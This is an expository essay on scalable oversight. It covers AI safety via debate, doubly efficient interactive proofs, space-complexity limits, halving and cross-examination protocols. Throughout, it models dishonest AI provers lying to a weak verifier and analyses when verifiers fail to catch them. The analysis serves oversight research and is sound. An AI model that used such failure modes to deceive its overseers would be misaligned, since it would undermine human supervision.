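# AI debate if some efficient computations cannot be cheaply verified

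## What does it mean to check a computation for less than it costs to run?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research about supervising AI systems on work too long or too difficult for people to check directly. One of its main proposals is AI safety via debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge, who could not have worked out the answer alone, decides between them. The theory behind the proposal comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computational complexity theory that studies how a weak but trusted party can check the claims of a powerful, untrusted one. Researchers in this field count how many steps of computation it takes to find an answer, to argue for it, and to check the argument.

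The AI system Kosmos illustrates the practical problem. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad research goal, and it works for up to 12 hours before writing three or four reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers in an average run. They estimate that an expert would need about four months to do the same work, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. The research groups that tried the system estimated about six months.

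Every statement in a Kosmos report cites a paper or a piece of code, so a reader can check any one of them, but checking them all would mean redoing months of work. Mitchener and colleagues therefore took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to reproduce each one independently. Overall, 79.4% of the statements held up, but only 57.9% of those that combined the data with the literature did. The overall average is useful, but it is much less help in judging whether a single report's main conclusion is right, because about one statement in five is wrong and the reader doesn't know which. Repeating the whole analysis would settle the matter, but would require all the work that the scientist hoped to save.

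### Counting the steps

Complexity theory measures a computation by how its number of steps grows with the length of the input, n. A computation runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Theorists use it as a rough stand-in for what is feasible at all, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe it as the answers that a computer can find easily.

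"Easily" is an overstatement. Suppose the input is a million symbols long (n = 10⁶) and the analysis takes n³ = 10¹⁸ steps. One processor running a billion steps per second would need about 32 years. A large data centre could finish in a reasonable time, but an overseer with a laptop could not.

Near-linear time, written Õ(n), is far smaller. It means n multiplied by some power of the logarithm of n. For n = 10⁶, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20, so n log n is about 2 × 10⁷. A checker that takes a few times 10⁷ steps finishes in a few hundredths of a second and does less than a ten-billionth of the work of the original analysis. It could not do much less, because reading the input already takes a million steps.

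The running time, written T, is the total number of steps in a computation. Checking also depends heavily on two other quantities, depth and space. Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, however many processors are available. Adding up a million numbers takes about a million additions but has a depth of only 20, because the processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. A simulation in which each moment depends on the one before is deep because its steps must run in order. Space, written S, is the memory that a computation uses. One processor adding up the million numbers in order needs very little memory beyond the input, only enough for a running total and its place in the list.

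Some of what people now ask of AI systems fits this picture closely. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes a challenge to AI companies from theoretical physics. The challenge was a calculation, chosen because it looked computationally hard, whereas nobody can tell in advance how hard a new idea will be to find. Anthropic's model Claude met the challenge about a month later. Kosmos fits less well, because some of its steps require judgment about what a paper has established, and much of the theory applies only to computations with an exact mathematical description.

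### One prover and one verifier

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted party, the prover, tries to convince a weak but trusted party, the verifier, that a claim is true. In AI oversight, the prover is the AI model, and the verifier is a human or a procedure that consults humans sparingly. The two exchange messages in rounds, and the verifier may toss coins so that the prover can't predict its questions. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. An honest prover is one that follows the protocol.

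A protocol needs two properties. Completeness means that the verifier accepts if the claim is true and the prover is honest. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. A single run can have a lower probability of rejection, because the protocol can be repeated. If a dishonest prover has a one-in-two chance of passing each run, its chance of passing 30 independent runs is about one in a billion.

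Some claims are easy to prove in this sense. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017) gives the example of a clique, such as five people in a large network who all know one another. Finding such a group may take a long search, but once the prover has named the five people, the verifier only has to look up ten pairs. It is harder to prove that the network contains no such group, because the prover has no group to name. The prover can still convince the verifier by answering random questions, and Goldreich presents a fairly simple procedure for this.

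Random questions aren't enough by themselves, though. Suppose a prover makes a claim about the final result of a long series of additions and multiplications. It states the two numbers that went into the last operation, and the verifier checks that they give the claimed result. The verifier then picks one of the two at random and asks for the numbers that produced it, and so on down to the input, which it can read for itself. An honest prover always passes. A prover that starts from a false result must lie about at least one of the two numbers at each step, but if it lies about only one, the verifier picks that one only half the time. If the computation is D operations deep, the verifier's chance of following the lies all the way to the input can be as small as 1 in 2ᴰ. That is about one in a million at depth 20 and negligible at depth 100. The lecture notes *Computational Efficiency and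 Delegation* (Vasudevan, 2021) use this protocol as an example of one that is fast and complete but not sound. Repeating it enough times to make it sound would use up all the computation it saved.

### The three demands

Vasudevan defines a doubly efficient interactive proof as an interactive proof in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time, the verifier runs in time Õ(n), and soundness holds even against cheating provers with unlimited computing power.

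The limit on the honest prover was new. A 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, provides an interactive proof for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But for a computation that uses S bits of memory, the prover needs a number of steps that is 2 raised to a multiple of S log S. If the multiple is one, a computation that uses 100 bits needs about 10²⁰⁰ steps. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, call the result "completely impractical". Complexity theorists named this kind of prover Merlin, after the wizard. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, wanted a "muggle", their term for a prover without magical powers.

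In oversight, the honest prover's running time matters because a developer can train a model to argue honestly only if the model can find the honest arguments. If a true claim takes 10²⁰⁰ steps to defend, no model will defend it, and training will have to reward something else. Polynomial time is still a loose limit. A prover that needed the square of the original running time, 10³⁶ steps in the example above, would satisfy the definition but would be too slow to use.

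The verifier's time is limited because the problem is in P, so a verifier allowed any polynomial amount of time could ignore the prover and do the computation itself. Authors set different limits. Goldreich deliberately leaves "almost linear" vague, and for some results lets it include n raised to any power slightly above 1. Chen and colleagues require only that the verifier take significantly less time than T.

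In oversight, the verifier's time stands for human attention, which *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes as "typically one of the most expensive resources". The paper measures attention by the number of bits of a debate that the judge has to read. Steps of computation are a cruder measure. A person who made one decision every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than six years to make 2 × 10⁷ decisions, so a near-linear verifier that a computer can run easily is still hopeless for a person. In any realistic scheme, software has to carry out nearly all of the verifier's steps, and we need to count separately how many times it consults a human.

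The honest prover must run efficiently, but soundness must hold even against a dishonest prover that has unlimited computing power and adapts its lies to each question. Every real machine has limits, but an overseer may not know what a new model can do, and a guarantee that held only against weak provers would be no more reliable than the overseer's estimate of the model's strength. With soundness against unlimited provers, a claim the verifier accepts is very probably true, whatever the model's motives. Weaker systems, called arguments, are sound only against provers with limited computing power, and they rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

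### Adding a rival

A second prover would fix the coin-tossing protocol. If this prover knows the correct values, it can tell the verifier which of the two numbers is false, and the verifier can trace the false claim down to the input without tossing coins. Debate uses this idea by having two provers with opposed claims compete before a verifier.

The exact definition is in Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. A debate has two provers, A and B, and a verifier V. A argues that the answer is yes and B that it is no. All three can put questions to a black box, called an oracle, that stands for human judgment. Three quantities describe the protocol:

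- the running time of the honest provers,
- the running time of the verifier,
- the number of questions, q, that the verifier puts to the oracle.

A prover's query to the oracle represents a model predicting what a person would say, while a verifier's query requires a developer to ask someone. The number q is therefore the number of human judgments a debate needs during training. After training, the models still debate but no human takes part, and the user trusts A's answer unless B has objected.

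Completeness and soundness change slightly because each side now has an honest strategy. If the true answer is yes, an honest A must win with probability at least c > 1/2 against every possible B. If the true answer is no, an honest B must keep A's chance of winning to at most s < 1/2 against every possible A. The dishonest side may again have unlimited computing power. In a doubly efficient debate, the honest provers run in polynomial time, and the verifier's time grows at most in proportion to the length of the input and of a single question to the oracle. q grows more slowly than the input, or ideally doesn't grow at all.

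Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, a task much like a small part of a Kosmos run. Model A goes through the studies and explains which ones it leaves out and why. Suppose A leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If B disputes this estimate, human raters look at only that study, not the rest of the literature. A wins if the share of raters who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

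This saving requires a stronger assumption. A debate is sound only if one of the two provers is honest and able to find the other's mistakes, whereas a protocol with a single prover is sound whatever that prover does. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that the assumption is realistic, so in *How to Avoid Debate* they return to protocols with one prover.

### Where the ideas came from

Goldwasser and colleagues presented the first version of their paper in 2008 with delegated computation in mind, not AI. In delegated computation, a weak device hands a job to a stronger machine and wants proof that the result is correct. One of their examples was SETI@home, which sent chunks of radio telescope data to volunteers' computers to search for signs of extraterrestrial life. A malicious volunteer could falsely report that a chunk contained nothing. Ten years later, Irving and colleagues proposed debate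 as a way of training AI systems. They limited the judge to polynomial time but put no limit on the debaters, and they described the comparison with complexity theory as only an analogy. The 2023 definition joined the two lines of work by requiring honest debaters to run in polynomial time too.

Researchers have since found doubly efficient interactive proofs for large parts of P, mainly for computations that have low depth or use modest memory. They have not found them for all of P, and Vasudevan considers it unlikely that every problem in P has one. An AI developer's computers may easily be able to run a long, deep, memory-intensive analysis whose result no single prover could prove to a verifier that runs in near-linear time. If such problems exist, what does AI oversight lose, how much of that loss can a second prover recover, and what can an overseer do when there is no second prover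 to trust?

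## Does every efficient computation have a cheap single-prover proof?

Some efficient computations probably have no single-prover proof that a near-linear-time verifier can check, although nobody has proved this. Vasudevan gives the main reason. If one prover can convince such a verifier of the answer to a problem, then a computer working alone can find that answer in near-linear space, given enough time. Most complexity theorists expect some problems in P to need more memory than that, and those problems would have no doubly efficient proof. But theorists have misjudged memory before. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that a computation can run in memory close to the square root of its number of steps, far less than researchers had long thought necessary. The argument from memory therefore applies only to problems that take more than about n² steps.

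### One machine can play both parties

BPP is defined by a simpler limit, on time. It is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 if it may toss coins. As with interactive proofs, repetition makes the chance of error tiny. Most theorists believe that BPP equals P, meaning that coin tosses don't let polynomial-time algorithms solve any more problems.

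Every problem with a doubly efficient proof is in BPP, because a single program can run both the honest prover and the verifier, pass the messages between them, and answer yes if the verifier accepts. Both parties run in polynomial time, so the program does too. If the true answer is yes, the verifier accepts with high probability by completeness. If the true answer is no, the verifier rejects with high probability, because soundness holds against every prover, including the honest one.

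An efficient honest prover can therefore prove only what efficient computation could already establish, so its only benefit is to save the verifier work.

### The space bound

The limit on memory is stricter. If a single prover can prove a problem's answers to a near-linear-time verifier, then a computer can decide the problem in Õ(n) space. The proof adapts an older argument that polynomial space is enough to decide any problem with an interactive proof.

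For a fixed input, the possible exchanges between a prover and the verifier form a binary tree. Each edge is one bit of a message, and each path from the root to a leaf is one complete exchange. The verifier runs in near-linear time, so it can send and read at most Õ(n) bits, and no path is longer than that.

The value of a point in the tree is the probability that the verifier will accept if the prover plays as well as possible from there on. A program can compute these values from the leaves upwards.

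- At a leaf, the exchange is over. The program tries every sequence of coin tosses that the verifier could have made, keeps those that fit the exchange, and records the share that lead to acceptance.
- Where the prover sends the next bit, the value is the larger of the two values below, because the best prover chooses the better branch.
- Where the verifier sends the next bit, the value is the average of the two values below, weighted by how likely the verifier is to send each bit. The program finds these weights by trying all the coin tosses again.

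The value at the root is the best that any prover can achieve. It is high if the claim is true, because the honest prover already does well, and soundness keeps it low if the claim is false. The value therefore shows whether the claim is true.

The whole tree is too big to store, but the program can explore one path at a time and erase each part when it is finished. For each level of the current path, it stores the bit sent there and, if it has already explored one of the two branches, that branch's value. Exact values might be Õ(n) bits long, so storing one for each of Õ(n) levels would take about n² bits. The program can instead round each value to O(log n) bits. Taking the larger of two numbers or averaging them doesn't magnify their errors, so the rounding errors at most add up from level to level, and the total stays too small to confuse a true claim with a false one. Storing O(log n)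 bits for each of Õ(n) levels takes Õ(n) bits of memory.

For an input of a million symbols and an exchange of 2 × 10⁷ bits, 40 bits per value keep the total error below one in ten thousand. The stored values take about 100 megabytes. The search would take a number of steps about six million digits long, but the bound limits only space.

The space bound holds however slow the honest prover is. But it requires soundness against cheating provers with unlimited computing power, because the search finds the best lie that exists, however hard it would be to find in practice. Argument systems lack that guarantee, so they may allow a successful lie that no real prover could find. The search would find it and give the wrong answer, so the bound doesn't apply to these systems.

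### Does P need more than near-linear space?

It follows that if some problem in P needs more than near-linear space, no single prover can prove its answers to a near-linear-time verifier. One candidate is the problem of deciding whether a given program answers yes on given data within n³ steps, where n is the combined length of the program and data. If near-linear space were enough for this problem, it would be enough for every problem that a computer can solve in n³ steps. The obvious method is to run the program, which may use up to n³ cells of memory, but nobody has proved that every method needs more than about n cells.

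Theorists know that P and near-linear space are different classes. Suppose they were the same, and take any problem that a computer can solve with n² cells of memory. Add blanks to its input until the input is n² symbols long. The padded problem needs only memory linear in the length of its input, so by assumption it is in P. The blanks made the input only polynomially longer, so the original problem is also in P, and therefore in near-linear space. But the space hierarchy theorem, from 1965, shows that some problems solvable with n² cells of memory can't be solved with much less. The two classes therefore differ, but this argument doesn't show whether P contains problems outside near-linear space, or only the reverse.

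Either answer would settle a famous open question. If all of P fits in near-linear space, then P is smaller than PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial space, because by the hierarchy theorem some problems in PSPACE can't be solved in near-linear space. If P doesn't fit, then some problems in P can't be solved in logarithmic space, which is much smaller than near-linear space. Theorists believe both conclusions and have tried for decades to prove them. That helps explain why the question about near-linear space is hard, but it doesn't indicate which answer is right.

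P is expected not to fit mainly because computations of n³, n¹⁰ and n¹⁰⁰ steps would all have to run in roughly n cells of memory. For fifty years, the best general method hardly reduced memory at all. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed in the 1970s that a computation of t steps can run in about t/log t cells. For a million-symbol input and n³ steps, that reduces 10¹⁸ cells to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶.

### Time t in space √(t log t)

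Williams lowered the bound from t/log t to √(t log t). The theorem concerns multitape Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer. Such a machine has a fixed number of tapes, and each tape has a head that reads and writes one cell at a time and moves at most one cell per step.

The proof divides the computation into t/b blocks of b steps each. A head can't travel more than b cells during a block, so the block's result depends only on the block just before it and the few blocks that last changed the pieces of tape it uses. Tracing these dependencies back from the final block gives a tree up to t/b levels high, with about b bits at each node. A program that recomputed results as it needed them and kept b bits for every level would use b × t/b = t bits, so it would save no space.

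In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to evaluate such trees with less memory. Their algorithm adds intermediate results on top of data already in memory and removes them later, so all the levels can share one workspace of about b bits. Each level needs only about log b bits of its own. The total memory is about b + (t/b) log b bits, which is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

For t = n², the formula gives n√(2 log n), which is near-linear, so the space bound can't rule out a cheap proof for any problem that a multitape machine solves in about n² steps. With an input of a million symbols, a computation of n² = 10¹² steps would need about six million cells, ignoring constant factors. At n³ steps, the formula gives nearly eight billion cells for the same input, several hundred times more than n log n, and the gap widens as n grows.

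The problems that may lack a cheap proof are those in which a fairly short input leads to a very long calculation. In circuit evaluation, the input describes a circuit of simple logical operations and the values fed into it, and the task is to find the output. This is among the hardest problems in P, because every other problem in P can be translated into it, yet Williams shows that it needs only about √n memory cells, up to logarithmic factors. But the translation can make the input much longer. A computation of n³ steps becomes a circuit with at least about n³ operations, and evaluating that circuit takes about √(n³) cells.

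The theorem also disproves, for multitape machines, researchers' long-held assumption that t steps can't always be simulated in memory t raised to a fixed power below 1. Some had built further theorems on that assumption. The belief that some problems in P need more than near-linear space draws on much the same intuition, so it deserves less confidence now than it did in 2024. It is still more likely true than false, because bringing all of P into near-linear space would mean lowering the exponent from 1/2 to as close to zero as one likes. The natural way to try this is to apply the method again inside each block. But the Cook–Mertz algorithm has to extend each block's calculation to a polynomial and evaluate that, and Williams sees reason to think that doing this in little memory will be difficult.

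### Other machines and the results of 2026

Real computers can jump to any address in memory, but a tape head has to travel there, so a multitape machine may need about t² steps to imitate t steps of a random-access computer. This cancels the saving from the square root. Williams could extend the theorem only to programs whose sequence of memory accesses is easy to calculate in advance. The choice of model affects the exponents, though not which problems are in P. For an arbitrary program on an ordinary computer, the theorem doesn't guarantee that even n² steps fit in near-linear space. In the invited talk *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams (2026) announced joint work with Danil Sibgatullin that goes beyond multitape machines but had not yet appeared.

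For multitape machines, √(t log t) was still the best known space bound in August 2026, according to the catalogue entry *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*. The entry also notes that a preprint claiming √t was withdrawn in January after its author found an error. A correct proof of √t would not have helped here, because logarithmic factors don't matter for near-linear space. Bringing slower computations within the near-linear bound would require an exponent below 1/2.

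One-tape machines can now be simulated in less space than the square root of their running time. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers written by an internal model. One of them, listed in Fortnow (2026), *OpenAI Math Collection*, shows how to simulate t steps of a one-tape machine in space t^(2/5). One-tape computations of up to about n^2.5 steps therefore fit in roughly linear space. This doesn't raise the limit for multitape machines, because one-tape machines are often much slower.

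Randomised computations are harder to compress. The method behind the square-root theorem recomputes the same block many times, and a randomised computation would need the same coin tosses each time. Storing t tosses takes t bits, which uses up the space the method is meant to save. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, proved that t randomised steps can run in space t/√(log t). For 10¹² steps, that is about 1.6 × 10¹¹ cells, thousands of times more than near-linear space allows. The proof works by counting exactly how many sequences of coin tosses lead to acceptance. Ben Daniel also shows that exact counting in space t raised to a power below 1 would refute the Weak Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain search problems take. A large improvement would probably need a different method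 that exploits the fact that a good randomised algorithm rarely errs. In practice the difference may matter less, because most programs generate their random numbers from a short seed, and a run with a known seed is deterministic.

### Fast, frugal, or both at once

Everything so far concerns whether all of P has doubly efficient proofs. The space bound does not imply a negative answer to two narrower questions that are easy to confuse with this one.

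Some problems have one algorithm that is fast and another that uses little memory. These problems are in both P and near-linear space, so they satisfy both of the limits above. Vasudevan lists it as an open question whether all such problems have doubly efficient proofs. Every problem that a multitape machine solves in n² steps belongs to this group, but having both algorithms may not help in building such a proof. The fast algorithm may fill n² cells, so the verifier doesn't have time to read even one snapshot of its memory. The low-memory algorithm, which comes from the square-root theorem, needs only about n√(log n) cells, but its running time is exponential in that number. For a million-symbol input, the number of steps would be nearly two million digits long, and no honest prover could carry them out.

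The easier case is a single algorithm that runs quickly and uses little memory. The prover can run it, and each snapshot of its memory is small enough for the two parties to check. The known proofs for low-memory computations all start from such an algorithm, though descriptions of them can obscure this. The construction by Chen and colleagues needs one machine that meets both the time and memory limits. Their abstract describes proofs for every problem in PSPACE that a machine can decide within a certain time, which could be read as allowing a different algorithm for each limit.

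Low memory and polynomial running time can be hard to combine, even when each is achievable separately. The Cook–Mertz algorithm evaluates trees in slightly more than logarithmic space but doesn't run in polynomial time. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that uses nearly as little memory, (log n) to a power just above 1. This doesn't make the square-root simulation fast, because the trees in that simulation are exponentially large.

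### If the verifier may take n² steps

Near-linear time is a strict limit for a verifier, and software could often run for longer. For a million-symbol input, n² is 10¹² steps, which a processor running a billion steps per second finishes in about 17 minutes. The tree search also works for a verifier that takes n² steps, but the exchanges can be about n² bits long, so the space bound rises to about n² cells. By the square-root theorem, every multitape computation of up to about n⁴ steps fits in that much memory. In general, if the verifier takes nᶜ steps, the space bound can exclude only problems that need more than about n²ᶜ steps.

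This helps with any particular problem but not with P as a whole. Whatever power nᶜ limits the verifier's running time, P contains problems that take longer to solve, and any of these that need more than about nᶜ cells of memory have no such proof. The power has to stay fixed, because otherwise the verifier could solve every problem in P without a prover.

When an algorithm is fast and uses little memory, a verifier can check it in time bounded by a fixed power of the input length n. In the protocol of Chen and colleagues, the verifier's time is polynomial in the memory S and in 2^√(log T), where T is the running time. The second quantity grows very slowly with T. For a million-symbol input, it is about 200 when T is n³ and about 18,000 when T is n¹⁰. If S is near-linear in n, one fixed power of n is therefore enough for every polynomial running time. The protocol also handles some superpolynomial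 running times, up to n raised to a multiple of log n. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) had previously reached n raised to a multiple of √(log n/log log n). Both results depend on S staying small. If a computation's memory grows along with its running time, a verifier whose time is polynomial in S may need more steps than the computation itself.

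## Does a debate between two rivals need such proofs?

A debate can do without doubly efficient proofs if one of the two provers is honest and able to carry out the computation itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023 that such a debate can settle every problem in P, however much memory those problems turn out to need. If the verifier reads everything the provers write, a debate has the same near-linear limit on memory as a proof from a single prover. Rivalry alone doesn't remove that limit. One prover must also write out a long record of the computation that it can't change later, so that the other can point to the one place the verifier should check.

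### Halving the disputed run

Suppose a program runs for T steps on a given input and uses S bits of memory. Prover A claims that the program answers yes, and prover B disagrees. A snapshot of the program at any step, called a configuration, contains its memory contents, its place in that memory and its internal state. Together these determine what the program does next. A snapshot takes about S bits.

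A begins by stating the final snapshot, which includes the answer yes. The provers then narrow the dispute down.

1. A states the snapshot halfway through the disputed stretch of the run.
2. B picks the half that it considers false, and this half becomes the new disputed stretch.
3. They repeat this until the disputed stretch is one step long, which takes about log T rounds.
4. The verifier runs that one step. If the result matches A's snapshot, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

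An honest A with a true claim takes every snapshot from the real run, so the last step is correct whichever halves B picks. If A's claim is false, at least one half must be false in every round, since two true halves would make the whole stretch true. B finds the false half by running the program from the start of the stretch to the midpoint. If the result differs from A's snapshot, the first half is false. If it matches, the second half must be. The lie therefore survives into the last step, where the verifier catches it. (The instructions printed in the paper continue with the half that B did not dispute. This looks like a slip, because the proof works only with the disputed half.)

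To play honestly, A runs the program once. B runs T/2 steps to check the first midpoint, then T/4 to check the second, and so on, for a total of less than T steps. Simulating each step can take about log T operations, because the position in memory may be a number log T bits long. Each honest prover therefore needs O(T log T) operations, where O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of". The verifier reads about log T snapshots of S bits each and runs one step, so it takes O(S log T) time.

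If a run takes T = 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, and uses S = 10⁶ bits of memory, the dispute ends after 30 rounds. By then A has sent about 30 snapshots, or 3 × 10⁷ bits (less than four megabytes), and B has sent 30 bits. The verifier does about 1/36 as much work as the original run.

That saving is modest, but it grows quickly with the length of the run. Squaring the running time to 2⁶⁰ steps only doubles the number of rounds, and the verifier then does about 19 billion times less work than the run. Using more memory reduces the saving. If the billion-step run filled a billion bits of memory, the verifier would have to read about 30 times as many bits as the run has steps, so it would do less work by running the program itself.

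Halving is an old technique in the study of memory-limited computation, and Irving and colleagues used it in 2018 for provers with unlimited time. A program with S bits of memory can run for about 2ˢ steps before it repeats a snapshot and loops forever. Halving a run of that length takes only about S rounds, so the verifier needs about S² steps, but the honest provers need exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also tracked the provers' work and found that it is little more than the work of the run itself. If the program runs in polynomial time, the honest provers therefore do too.

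Halving also takes the verifier less work than the single-prover protocols for programs that run fast and use little memory, and it needs no algebra.

### Public debates and the limit on memory

Halving gives a near-linear verifier only if S is near-linear in the input length n. No other protocol can give a near-linear verifier for problems that need more space, as long as the verifier reads the whole exchange. This follows from a short derivation that extends the single-prover space bound to two provers who take turns.

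As before, the possible exchanges form a binary tree with at most Õ(n) levels, but now A chooses the branch at some points and B at others. A program can work out who wins from each point, starting at the leaves:

- At a leaf, the exchange is over, and the program runs the verifier to see who has won.
- Where A sends the next bit, A wins if at least one of the two branches is a win for A.
- Where B sends the next bit, A wins only if both branches are wins for A.

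The result at the root is the answer to the problem, because the honest A has a strategy that beats every B when the true answer is yes, and the honest B has one that beats every A when it is no. Exploring one path at a time, as in the single-prover search, takes a few bits of memory for each level, and running the verifier at a leaf takes at most Õ(n) more memory. A computer working alone can therefore decide the problem in Õ(n) space. If the verifier tosses coins, the program stores rounded probabilities instead of wins and losses, which adds only a logarithmic factor.

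This is essentially a classic result about alternating machines, whose steps include choices by two opposed players. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of strong provers persuading a weak verifier back to Chandra and colleagues' 1981 work on these machines.

Rivalry alone therefore lets a near-linear verifier settle every problem that has an algorithm running in polynomial time and near-linear space. No public debate with such a verifier can settle a problem that needs more space, however strong and honest the provers are, and most theorists expect that some problems in P do need more. As in the single-prover case, having one fast algorithm and a different one that uses little memory is not enough, because halving needs a single run that is both fast and low in memory.

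The derivation depends on both provers seeing everything. If the verifier can instead send each prover private messages, B has to reply without knowing what the verifier has told A. B must therefore make the same choice at many points in the tree, and the program can no longer evaluate those points separately. According to *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010), Feige and Kilian proved that private debates can settle every problem solvable in exponential time, if the provers have unlimited computing power and the verifier runs in polynomial time. Public debates with the same parties can settle only the problems in PSPACE, which theorists believe is a smaller class.

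### A transcript that A cannot change

Cross-examination is a simpler way to use secrecy. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced it to AI debate in 2020. The provers and the verifier may question separate copies of a prover that can't see one another's answers, and in the version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues the verifier may also look up selected parts of the debate without reading the rest. Their protocol has three moves:

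1. A writes out the transcript of the whole run, giving the result of every step in order and ending with the answer.
2. B names one step that A got wrong, along with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The verifier looks up those few entries and runs the step. If A's entry is correct, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

For example, suppose the program adds 3, 5, 4 and 6 in order. The correct running totals are 3, 8, 12 and 18, but A claims the final total is 19. If A writes 3, 8, 12, 19, B can point to the last entry, because 12 + 6 is not 19. A can move the false step earlier by writing 3, 8, 13, 19. The last entry then follows from the one before it, but B can point to the third, because 8 + 4 is not 13.

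The same argument works for any program. If A's transcript differs from the true run, everything before the first wrong entry is correct, so that entry can't follow from what came before. An honest B finds it by running the program and comparing results. If A's transcript is correct throughout, every entry passes the check and B has no error to point to.

Both honest provers again need O(T log T) steps. The verifier needs O(l log T), where l is the length of a query to the oracle that represents human judgment. For a program that never queries the oracle, this is about log T. In the billion-step example, the verifier reads only the position of the disputed step, which is a 30-bit number, and a few other short items, whereas with halving it had to read 3 × 10⁷ bits. Neither bound depends on the amount of memory S.

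The verifier must also check that B has named the right earlier entries. One way is to write the program as a circuit, a fixed network of simple operations in which anyone can look up where each operation gets its inputs. A standard conversion turns T steps of a multitape machine into about T log T operations.

The protocol would fail if A could wait for B's objection before supplying the entries. A would answer that 13 + 6 = 19 if asked about the last addition, and that 8 + 4 = 12 if asked about the one before. Both sums are correct, but the third total is 13 in one and 12 in the other. Requiring A to write the transcript in advance prevents this, and so does questioning separate copies of A. A copy asked only for the third total can't tell which of the two additions is under dispute. If the copies agree on their answers beforehand, those answers form a fixed transcript containing an error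 that B can find. For language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer could get the effect of a separate copy by querying the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context.

The space bound doesn't rule out this protocol. Searching the tree of a public debate took little memory because the verifier had to read the whole exchange, which kept it short. Here the exchange is about T bits long, and the verifier reads only a tiny part of it. Searching the tree would take about T bits of memory, and every computation of T steps fits in about that much anyway, so the search no longer shows that the problem needs little memory. Every problem in P can be solved in time polynomial in n, so each has a debate with cross-examination in which the honest provers take polynomial time and the verifier takes logarithmic time.

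Debate gets past the space bound more because the transcript is fixed than because there is a rival. By the PCP theorem, a prover can encode a long solution so that a verifier gets useful evidence about its correctness from three randomly chosen bits. The encoding spreads any error over a large share of the string, so a few random checks are likely to hit it. In a plain transcript, only one entry in a billion may be false, and random checks would almost certainly miss it. Like the transcript, the encoded string has to be fixed before the prover learns which bits the verifier will read. In a debate, the encoding is unnecessary because the rival knows where the error is.

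The claim about "every problem in P" also requires that the provers and the verifier agree on a program and that A can write out the program's run. If a model can't spell out how it reached an answer, there is no transcript to dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful systems may carry out efficient computations that have no human-checkable transcript of reasonable length. Li and colleagues, who have two results on claims that split repeatedly into smaller claims, describe doubly efficient debate as solving a more limited class of problems.

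The condition applies only to checking an answer, not to finding one, so it is looser than it may seem. Suppose a model proposes a plan, and there is a long but explicit procedure for checking such plans. A may find the plan by any method, and the provers then debate only a run of the checking procedure, with the plan as part of its input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the same bounds on work hold in this case, although they count the honest provers' work only after the provers have the plan.

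### How few bits can the verifier read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the debate and the input together, to be sure of the right answer. They don't limit the length of the debate or the power of the provers.

If a circuit of s operations solves the problem, the verifier needs to read only log s + 3 bits. A writes down the result of every operation, and B names one that is wrong. The verifier reads the name, which takes log s bits, then the disputed result and its two inputs, which are one bit each. The total is 33 bits for a billion operations and 63 bits for 10¹⁸.

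For shallow circuits, a different debate sometimes lets the verifier read fewer bits. It resembles the coin-tossing protocol, but the provers choose the path. Suppose the circuit consists of AND and OR operations, and one prover claims that the output is 0. If an AND gives 0, at least one of its inputs must be 0, so this prover points to an input it says is 0. If an OR gives 0, both its inputs must be 0, so the opponent tries to refute the claim by pointing to an input it says is 1. They continue down to a single bit of the original input, which the verifier reads. In total, the verifier reads one bit for each level of the circuit, plus the input bit. This doesn't help with deep circuits. With a million-bit input and a circuit of n² operations and depth n, the verifier would read about a million bits, compared with 43 if A writes out a transcript.

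If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the verifier in a debate must read at least log n bits. Each bit it reads can send it to one of two places next, so a verifier that reads q bits can reach only about 2^q different places over all possible debates. Those places must include all n bits of the input, because changing a bit the verifier can never reach could change the right answer without changing its decision. Letting the verifier choose at random which bits to read, and err a third of the time, lowers the minimum by at most three bits.

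For an input of a million bits, the minimum is therefore about 20. The paper gives this as the number of queries that verification requires "regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem, which is too generous as a statement about exact counts, since its own upper bound for a circuit of 10¹⁸ operations is 63. That is still very few bits, and nobody can yet show that hard problems need many more than the minimum. A proof that some problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, needs log n + 6 bits would also prove that it needs circuits of at least 8n operations, but the best proven lower bound for a specific problem in NP is about 5n.

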